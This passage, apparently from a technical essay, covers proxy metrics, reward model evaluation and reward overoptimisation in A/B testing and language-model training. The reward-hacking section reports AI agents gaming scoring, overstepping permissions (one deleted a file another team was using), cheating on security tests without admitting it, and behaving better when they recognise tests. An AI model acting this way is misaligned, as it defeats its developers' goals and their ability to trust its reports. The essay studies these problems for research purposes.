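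A company can also check existing metrics without learning any weights. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, did this at ShareChat, an Indian video platform. They counted how often each metric gave a false alarm when both groups received the same product, missed the effect of a major change, or moved the wrong way in a test whose outcome the company had already confirmed. Three metrics never moved the wrong way. Using all three, with a stricter significance threshold for each, reduced missed effects by 35% compared with using daily active users alone. Alternatively, the company could run tests with 3.5 times fewer users.

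Zito and colleagues advise teams to try larger or longer experiments, or to include only users whom the change affects, before they build a proxy. These improvements may let teams measure G itself.

### When new interventions differ from old ones

These methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat the true effects in each test as independent draws from one fixed distribution. They call this a strong assumption, but found no significant evidence against it in their 307 tests. The assumption is most plausible when teams keep making small adjustments to the same system. A new kind of product change is more like a drug that works through a different mechanism, and Prentice would have required a new surrogate for such a drug.

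The assumption can also fail because teams learn what raises the proxy. Suppose a change to a news feed changes its quality by u and its sensationalism by v, which changes M by u + v and G by u − v/2. Across past experiments, u and v are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3, so the latent correlation is 0.90. If teams discover that sensationalism raises M and start to vary v as much as u, the correlation drops to 0.32. If the standard deviation of v rises to 1.5, the correlation is about −0.06.

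Each kind of change has the same effects as before, but the mix of changes is different, and that alone makes the old estimate of proxy quality useless. Larger experiments would not help unless they also measured G. The problem becomes harder when the people being measured also change their behaviour, which a later section covers.

Zito and colleagues describe a step that could cause such a shift. They found several metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow for the final proxy, and added them directly to the company's machine-learning systems. This led to several launches that improved users' long-term experience. But a system trained on a metric can search for ways to raise it far more intensively than a team reviewing a few launches, so its changes may differ from those in the earlier experiments.

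A proxy can also work on average but mislead for some users. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for scoring proxies in A/B tests, checks for groups of users in which the proxy gives the wrong signal. For example, a proxy with a high overall correlation may reward clickbait in one group. If that group grows, or if teams begin to design for it, the overall correlation will fall.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a new trial measures only M. According to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), existing methods generally assume that patients with the same M and the same treatment will have the same average G as in the earlier study. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that methods that estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox from several trials also assume, for example, linear relationships and normal distributions.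 *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) instead examines whether a surrogate stays aligned with G across a range of possible populations. The analyst must choose this range, and data from old trials cannot show whether it is wide enough to include the next treatment.

Companies have an advantage because they can keep measuring G after a launch. Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes that the company launched because of their proxy results. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of those launches on G. It also tests the proxy on the changes that scored well, where selection makes errors most likely. Their holdbacks showed that some launches had slightly harmed the north star. Zito and colleagues also refit the proxy every five to six months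 so that its weights can follow gradual shifts in what teams build. A sudden shift can still do harm until the company has enough new measurements of G.

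## How is the training signal for a language model chosen?

Developers of language models can rarely compare proxies across hundreds of past experiments, as a technology company can, because each candidate training signal needs its own training run and someone must then judge the resulting model. They therefore look for easier tests that predict which signal will produce the best model.

The signal M is a score for each response, or for everything an agent does during a task. The score may come from a reward model, from another language model that grades the work against a written rubric, or from a program that checks the result, such as software tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as lossy compressions of what people want. A reward model reduces many people's differing preferences to one number. A language model used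 as a grader passes on its own biases, and a test that checks only the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. They usually then fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(M_A − M_B)).

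A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

Developers compare reward models by keeping some response pairs out of training and measuring how often each model scores the preferred response higher. This share is the model's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark, ranks reward models this way on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety.

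Accuracy is an average over pairs, so it has the same weakness as correlation. On random pairs, the noisy proxy B from the earlier comparison is 75% accurate, while proxy A, with its rare false bonuses, is about 99.99% accurate. Yet B is the better choice for best-of-n with many thousands of candidates.

Reward models make rare errors of this kind. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that scored outputs higher if they mentioned goblins. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which reinforced the habit. Few ordinary test pairs involve goblins, so an error like this barely lowers a reward model's accuracy.

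### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models. They trained each one on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward model, which stands in for G, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimised the same language model once against the proxy and once against the gold reward model, then calculated what share of the possible gain in G optimising against the proxy had produced.

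The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helped predict the results, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different ones. Flipping labels also creates obvious differences in quality, so a developer choosing between several carefully trained reward models has a harder task.

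The most useful test pairs depended on the strength of the optimisation. For best-of-n, the reward model's accuracy predicted results best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. Pairs comparing excellent responses with middling ones worked better for PPO, which moves the model further from its starting point. Matching the type of prompt helped less with PPO. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. For the same labelling budget, Wen and colleagues got better predictions by using more responses per prompt.

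*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the language model Qwen3-8B. M rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

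A reward model can choose the better reply for the wrong reason. If a user has just frozen during a presentation, it may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but justify the choice by citing the sympathetic reply's bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that failed to identify what made the reply better, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training a language model against a reward model that favours bullet points can lead it to use more of them without becoming more sympathetic.

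Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a fidelity score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons also match a reference explanation. They compared seven reward models by the average test results of the language models trained with them. The table gives the range of correlations across the three benchmarks. The second row leaves out RRM-32B and is recalculated from the published scores of the other six.

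| | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| All seven reward models | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Without RRM-32B | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Most of the contrast between accuracy and the fidelity score comes from the one training run that collapsed. The collapse could be foreseen from the fidelity score but not from accuracy, which is a real advantage, but it is one case. Among the other six runs, the fidelity score was only somewhat better.

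The study has other limits. Lai and colleagues trained only one language model. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Two of the seven reward models had been trained to do well on a version of the fidelity score. And a reward model's written reasons may not be what determined its choice.

Accuracy can also mislead when developers train reward models to maximise it. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct choices, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with bad reasons rose from 40% to 47%. The language model trained with this reward model still scored slightly higher on average than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B (59.4 against 59.1). Rewarding Qwen3-14B for both correct choices and good reasons improved the language model's average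 more clearly, to 61.7.

Preferences also differ between people. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of responses that were both of high general quality, but only one met a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model they tested reached about 76% accuracy. They report that accuracy on these pairs predicted results after optimisation better than earlier benchmarks of this type did. However, they measured those results with the same personal criteria they had used to build the pairs, and some of the advantage comes from that overlap.

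### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. It compares each response's score with the average score of the model's other responses, so if all the likely responses score about the same, the model gets almost no training signal.

Suppose a language model gives one of three possible responses to a prompt. Reward model P ranks all three correctly, while reward model Q puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

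| Response | Probability | G | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 39% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

P barely separates the two responses that the model gives 99% of the time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, G initially rises about 60 times faster with Q than with P. But a model trained with Q ends up always giving the fair response, so G stops at 0.5, whereas training with P eventually raises G to 1. Q is therefore better for a short training run and P for a long one.

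Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of M across the responses that the current model gives to a prompt. The time needed to raise G by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all scores by a constant would raise the variance without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

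In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as G. Five were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the variance to 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five.

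The perfectly accurate reward model raised G much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in G had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because Razin and colleagues chose to include the perfectly accurate model, which was artificial and slow, and they say the correlation is not always negative.

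In the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised G faster than training on G itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. With longer training, G levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on the proxies, and sometimes fell. The next section examines this overoptimisation. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of G with a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. A developer with little time might therefore prefer a high-variance reward model, while one who wants to stay close to the base policy might put more weight on accuracy.

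None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

Reward variance depends on the language model as well as on the reward model. A reward model may give widely different scores to a weak model's typical responses but nearly equal scores to all of a strong model's responses. Razin and colleagues proved that for some pairs of reward models, each trains one group of starting models quickly and another arbitrarily slowly. They also trained several language models with four public reward models, and found that which reward model led to the highest G depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in M, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in G.

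These results suggest measuring a reward model's accuracy on responses from the model it will be used to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained Pythia poorly when they were accurate on other models' responses but not on Pythia's own. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from using the trained model's own responses. The difference probably comes from how each group made its reward models. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which should reduce accuracy on all kinds of response, so the damage should be visible in any reasonable sample. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different sets of responses, so the errors were concentrated on particular kinds of response. Commercial reward models are probably more like these, since developers usually train them on whatever comparisons they already have.

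### The optimal reward problem

The idea that the best reward depends on the learner is older than language models. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) separated the designer's goal, G, from the reward the agent receives, M. Its optimal reward problem is to find the reward function M that leads to the highest expected G when a given agent learns from it in a given range of environments.

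An agent with unlimited time and computing power can receive G as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that a limited agent can often score higher on G with a different reward.

Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead. A snack worth 1 is one step away, and a meal worth 10 is two steps away, through an empty corridor. Eating either ends the task. If the reward is G, the agent takes the snack. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for stepping into the corridor, the agent steps in, sees the meal and eats it, so G is 10 instead of 1.

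The same bonus would stop a far-sighted agent from ever eating. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping in and out of the corridor forever is worth about 100, so the agent would keep doing that. If its reward were G, it would go straight to the meal. Unlike potential-based shaping, the optimal reward problem allows rewards that would mislead a perfect optimiser, as long as they help the agent that will use them.

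Solving the problem requires measuring G for agents trained with many different rewards. This takes little compute in a small simulation. With a large language model, each measurement requires a training run, which developers hoped to avoid by ranking reward models on fixed pairs.

### Distances between reward functions

Other researchers have tried to compare M and G directly, without training anything. The difference between their scores would be a misleading measure, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the scores but not the ranking of policies.

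Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes the part of each reward function that shaping could have added. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two functions over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into the distance

√((1 − ρ)/2).

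The distance is 0 when the functions are equivalent, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are opposites. For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, shaping can only add the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average score removes it. The subtraction is useful because a reward model may give high scores to all responses to easy prompts, which raises its overall correlation with G but doesn't help the language model learn which response is better.

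Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising M instead of G. The limit is weaker if the transitions chosen to compute the distance rarely include those that the optimised policy makes.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also removes shaping, along with any other differences that cannot matter given how the environment behaves. It then rescales both functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Among policy changes that raise M, the largest possible drop in G, as a share of G's full range, lies between two positive constants times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss.

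Both distances require values of G, so they are most useful in experiments where G is known. Calculating STARC also requires knowing how the environment behaves and covering every possible transition, which is impractical for a language model because the number of possible responses is enormous.

Developers measure a reward model's average error on a sample of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error ensures low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

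Suppose M equals G except for one terrible response, which has a G of −1 and an M of 1. If the base policy gives this response once in 10,000 times, the average error is only 0.0002, but an optimiser that maximises M may still choose it every time. To be sure that no response with probability at least p has an error above ε, the average error would have to be at most pε. If p is one in a million and ε is 0.1, that limit is one in ten million. A particular response of several hundred words is usually far less likely than one in a million, so a developer could never verify an average error small enough to rule out a large error on it.

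Fluri and colleagues showed that the same mismatch can occur when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. More test data from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the average error but would not remove the problem, because optimisation changes which responses the model gives.

### Executable tests as proxies

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. The program does not reward bullet points or mentions of goblins, but it still measures only part of the goal, and it can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

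A checker may reject a correct answer, for example because it is written in an unexpected but equivalent form. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the checker wrongly rejected over 38% of the responses they examined from a set of maths training problems, which slowed training. Adding a small language model to look for correct answers among the rejected ones sped training up.

Software tests can also reject valid solutions. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and it uses the projects' own tests to check whether a fix works. In 2024, OpenAI asked software developers to review 1,699 of the problems, and the developers flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. For example, a test may require a particular error message that the task description doesn't mention.

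A test may also accept work that people would not use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in a filtered version of SWE-bench. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged about half of these fixes, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The tests check whether the software works, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

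A test that wrongly rejects a good attempt mainly wastes that attempt, and training can still succeed if the test accepts other good ones. If the test wrongly accepts a bad attempt, training reinforces it, so similar attempts become more common as training continues. A developer choosing between two imperfect tests should therefore usually worry more about what each one wrongly accepts.

But a model also learns very little from a test it almost always fails. If the model passes a test with probability p and receives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model passes half the time, and about 0.001 when it passes once in 1,000 attempts. By Razin and colleagues' argument, a strict test may then be the best signal for a capable model but a poor one for a weaker model, which might learn faster from a rubric that gives partial credit.

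### Rubrics and judges

A rubric can cover qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity. But the judge has to interpret the criteria, and it may score a failed task highly because the account of it is polished.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and a program checked the final state of the database to see whether each request had been completed. A language model also judged each attempt without seeing the program's result. With a generic rubric, it passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. The researchers then used attempts with known outcomes to improve the rubric's wording automatically, and the rate on new tasks dropped to 11.5%.

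False passes fell by a third, not by roughly half as they describe it. The difference is three attempts, from nine to six of the 52 failed attempts. Overall agreement with the database check did not improve significantly. The same small 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might make far fewer of these mistakes.

Even so, false-pass rates like these matter when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its successes. If the judge also passes 17.3% of the failures, only 57% of the attempts it rewards are real successes. If it passes 11.5% of the failures, 66% are. Training would then reinforce whatever the falsely passed attempts have in common, such as a confident closing message.

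A scoring rule made only of surface features fails more completely. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. M rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mainly because the share of answers in the required form dropped from 90% before training to 11% afterwards.

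The rule rewarded responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew to the limit and the final answer was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell how much of the drop comes from this and how much from a learned preference for not answering. Either way, the rule gave no reward for answering. They suggest adding a term that rewards a correct answer, or at least a properly formatted one.

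Developers can also combine signals, such as tests for correctness and a rubric for readability. A later section covers whether several proxies are safer than one.

### How often do current models exploit the signal?

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the intended task. This is a looser use of the term than Skalse and colleagues' definition, which concerns how M and G rank policies. NIST, the US standards institute, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, and that the problem has become more pressing as developers rely more on reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

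Rates of cheating now differ greatly between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison that tests agents on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts cases where an agent interferes with the scoring, oversteps its permissions or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

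| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures. Differences of a few percentage points mean little with so few scenarios, because if the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 4% and 50% is much too large to explain this way. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

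A test may also underestimate how often a model will cheat in ordinary use, if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek R1 model. These rates can't be used to rank training signals because they don't show which signal each developer used. Comparing related models comes closer. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, took shortcuts substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. This is consistent with the view that models learn to take shortcuts by optimising an imperfect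 signal, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

Instructions to the model are a weak substitute for a better training signal. In one set of results that MIRI reproduces, a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. Asking the model not to cheat didn't change the rate, asking it not to reward hack reduced the rate to 70%, and asking it to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

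Developers can look for weaknesses in a signal before they train on it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, listed eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and built a system in which coding agents search a benchmark for them. Developers can also monitor a model's attempts at tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little.

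Monitoring only what a model says about its own work is less reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. It gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

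## How far should a given proxy be pushed?

Almost every proxy has errors, so whoever chooses one must also decide how hard to optimise it. The obvious test is to optimise the proxy harder in steps and measure G at each step. This is expensive when G is human judgement, because people have to rate new responses every time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

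### How the true objective rises and falls

With both methods, G rose to a peak and then fell while M kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and measure G from its starting value. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average results well:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The positive constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α makes the initial gains faster, and a larger β makes the gains fade sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable at very low pressure, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

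The peak is where the slope reaches zero. In best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where G = α²/(4β).

In reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where G = βd.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and β fell as size increased. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so almost all of the benefit came from a smaller β. A modest drop in β can move the peak a long way. If α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises G there from 1.36 to 1.79.

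Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in G mainly to the extremal mechanism. Longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and that pattern no longer holds for them.

More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The language model's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher G than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but G peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

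Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on G as stopping earlier. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised M but did not measurably raise G. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a developer cannot find the peak with best-of-n and then run reinforcement learning up to the same KL. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same M, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak in G.

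The curves also describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a weak proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a much higher M and a much lower G than the sponge answer. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold reward model scored slightly above the sponge answer.

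### Two proxies under different pressure

We can use the formulas to compare proxies. Suppose that under best-of-n, proxy 1 has α = 1 and β = 0.2, while proxy 2 has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

| n | d | G with proxy 1 | G with proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

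Proxy 1 peaks at 1.25 and proxy 2 at 1.60, but a developer who can generate only ten responses per prompt should still use proxy 1. Proxy 2 is better only above about 147 responses per prompt, and reaching its peak would take 24 million.

Hitting the peak exactly matters little. By the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the best d yields 75% of the maximum gain, which for proxy 1 takes 12 responses per prompt instead of 1,400. Overshooting slightly also does little harm, because doubling n from 1,400 raises d by only about 5%.

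In reinforcement learning, missing the best stopping point loses more of the gain. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, for any α and β, training for half the best number of steps yields 85% of the maximum gain, training for twice the best number yields 61%, and training for 2.7 times the best number yields none.

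Developers can postpone the fall by pausing to train a new reward model on fresh preferences. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances covered in each round sum to d, splitting a run of length d into k equal rounds raises the final G by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues also report diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

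They add that G declines similarly at high KL under direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without an explicit M.

Gao and colleagues' experiment does not account for ways the gold reward model can differ from what people want. The gold model's mistakes may resemble those of the proxies, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may no longer hold once language models can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do. It is also unclear whether the formulas apply to reward models that generate a written judgement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for such models but does not fit a formula.

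### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean pattern for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approached the question with a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed G with standard deviation σ, and any given response suits a prompt with probability p. The data compare C pairs of responses, and the policy may move at most K nats from the base policy. The expected gain in G is then at most

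σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)}).

This combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget, since moving K nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). This limit matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where G grows in proportion to √KL. The second comes from the data, since C comparisons involve at most 2C responses, of which about 2pC suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pC.

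Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this ceiling. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by at most about 2.3 nats. The gain grows even more slowly. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 24%.

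One experiment tested how the gain depends on data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy was trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used for best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(log C) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest average G, and 95% to 96% when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

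The returns to data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log C) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height and log C explained 99.0%, compared with 80% for √C. With noisy labels, log C fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log C). For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log C). Because all these fits are of the peak's height, they do not test the advice about the KL budget, which concerns the peak's location.

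In the model, moving further than the data support doesn't help, but it does no harm. The proxy is the best estimate of G from the data, already shrunk towards the average where the evidence is weak, so choosing the highest estimate never lowers expected G. A trained reward model, however, can score unfamiliar responses far too high, and choosing those responses can lower G.

A developer also cannot use the law to choose a starting budget, because nobody knows p for a real system. The law is most useful when more data arrive and the developer needs to adjust a budget that has already worked.

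### A penalty based on correlation

A developer who can't locate the peak can instead limit how far the policy moves in exchange for a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues base theirs on the correlation r between M and G under the base policy. When their bound promises an improvement, it is tighter than the simplified version given earlier. In standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in G ≥ [gain in M − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

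The proof uses the quantity M − rG, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy with divergence χ² can raise the average of this quantity by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The rest of the gain in M must be r times the gain in G. In the earlier example, χ² is 0.25 and M gains 0.4, so G must gain at least 0.20 if r = 0.9, and it must improve whenever r is above 0.6.

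The agent therefore maximises M minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, autonomous cars merge onto a motorway. G rewards short commutes and M rewards high average speed. Without a penalty, a car learns to park on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never has to slow down.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and M leaves out some political costs.
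- In a diabetes simulator, the agent gives insulin. G measures the patient's health risk, while M puts more weight on the cost of insulin.
- A language model trains on a small reward model (M), with a larger one as G.
- A robot waters tomatoes on a grid. M also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median G over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

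| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising M without a penalty left G far below its value under the base policy every time. With the χ² penalty on visits, G was higher than under the base policy in all five environments. The improvement was about 85% of that from training on G itself in the traffic and insulin environments, but only 16% in the pandemic environment.

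The KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same state, while the χ² penalty in the last column compares how often they visit each state. The difference matters in long tasks. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the penalties differ only in the type of divergence.

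These results depended on knowing G, because Laidlaw and colleagues used it to pick the best penalty weight. A developer who had to guess the weight would be safer with χ². With the language model, five of the nine χ² weights tested beat the base policy, compared with two of the nine KL weights.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. Sometimes no policy can make the bound positive, for example when every improvement requires an action that the base policy never takes. The penalty then prevents both harm and improvement. The guarantee also depends on r, which can be hard to estimate when errors are rare.

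For example, Proxy A from the earlier comparison gives rare false bonuses, and its true r is about 0.995. With that r, choosing n to maximise the bound would mean stopping at about n = 150, where G is 2.6 and still rising towards its peak near n = 1,000. But an analyst whose sample contained no false bonus would estimate r as 1, which removes the penalty.

### Quantilizers

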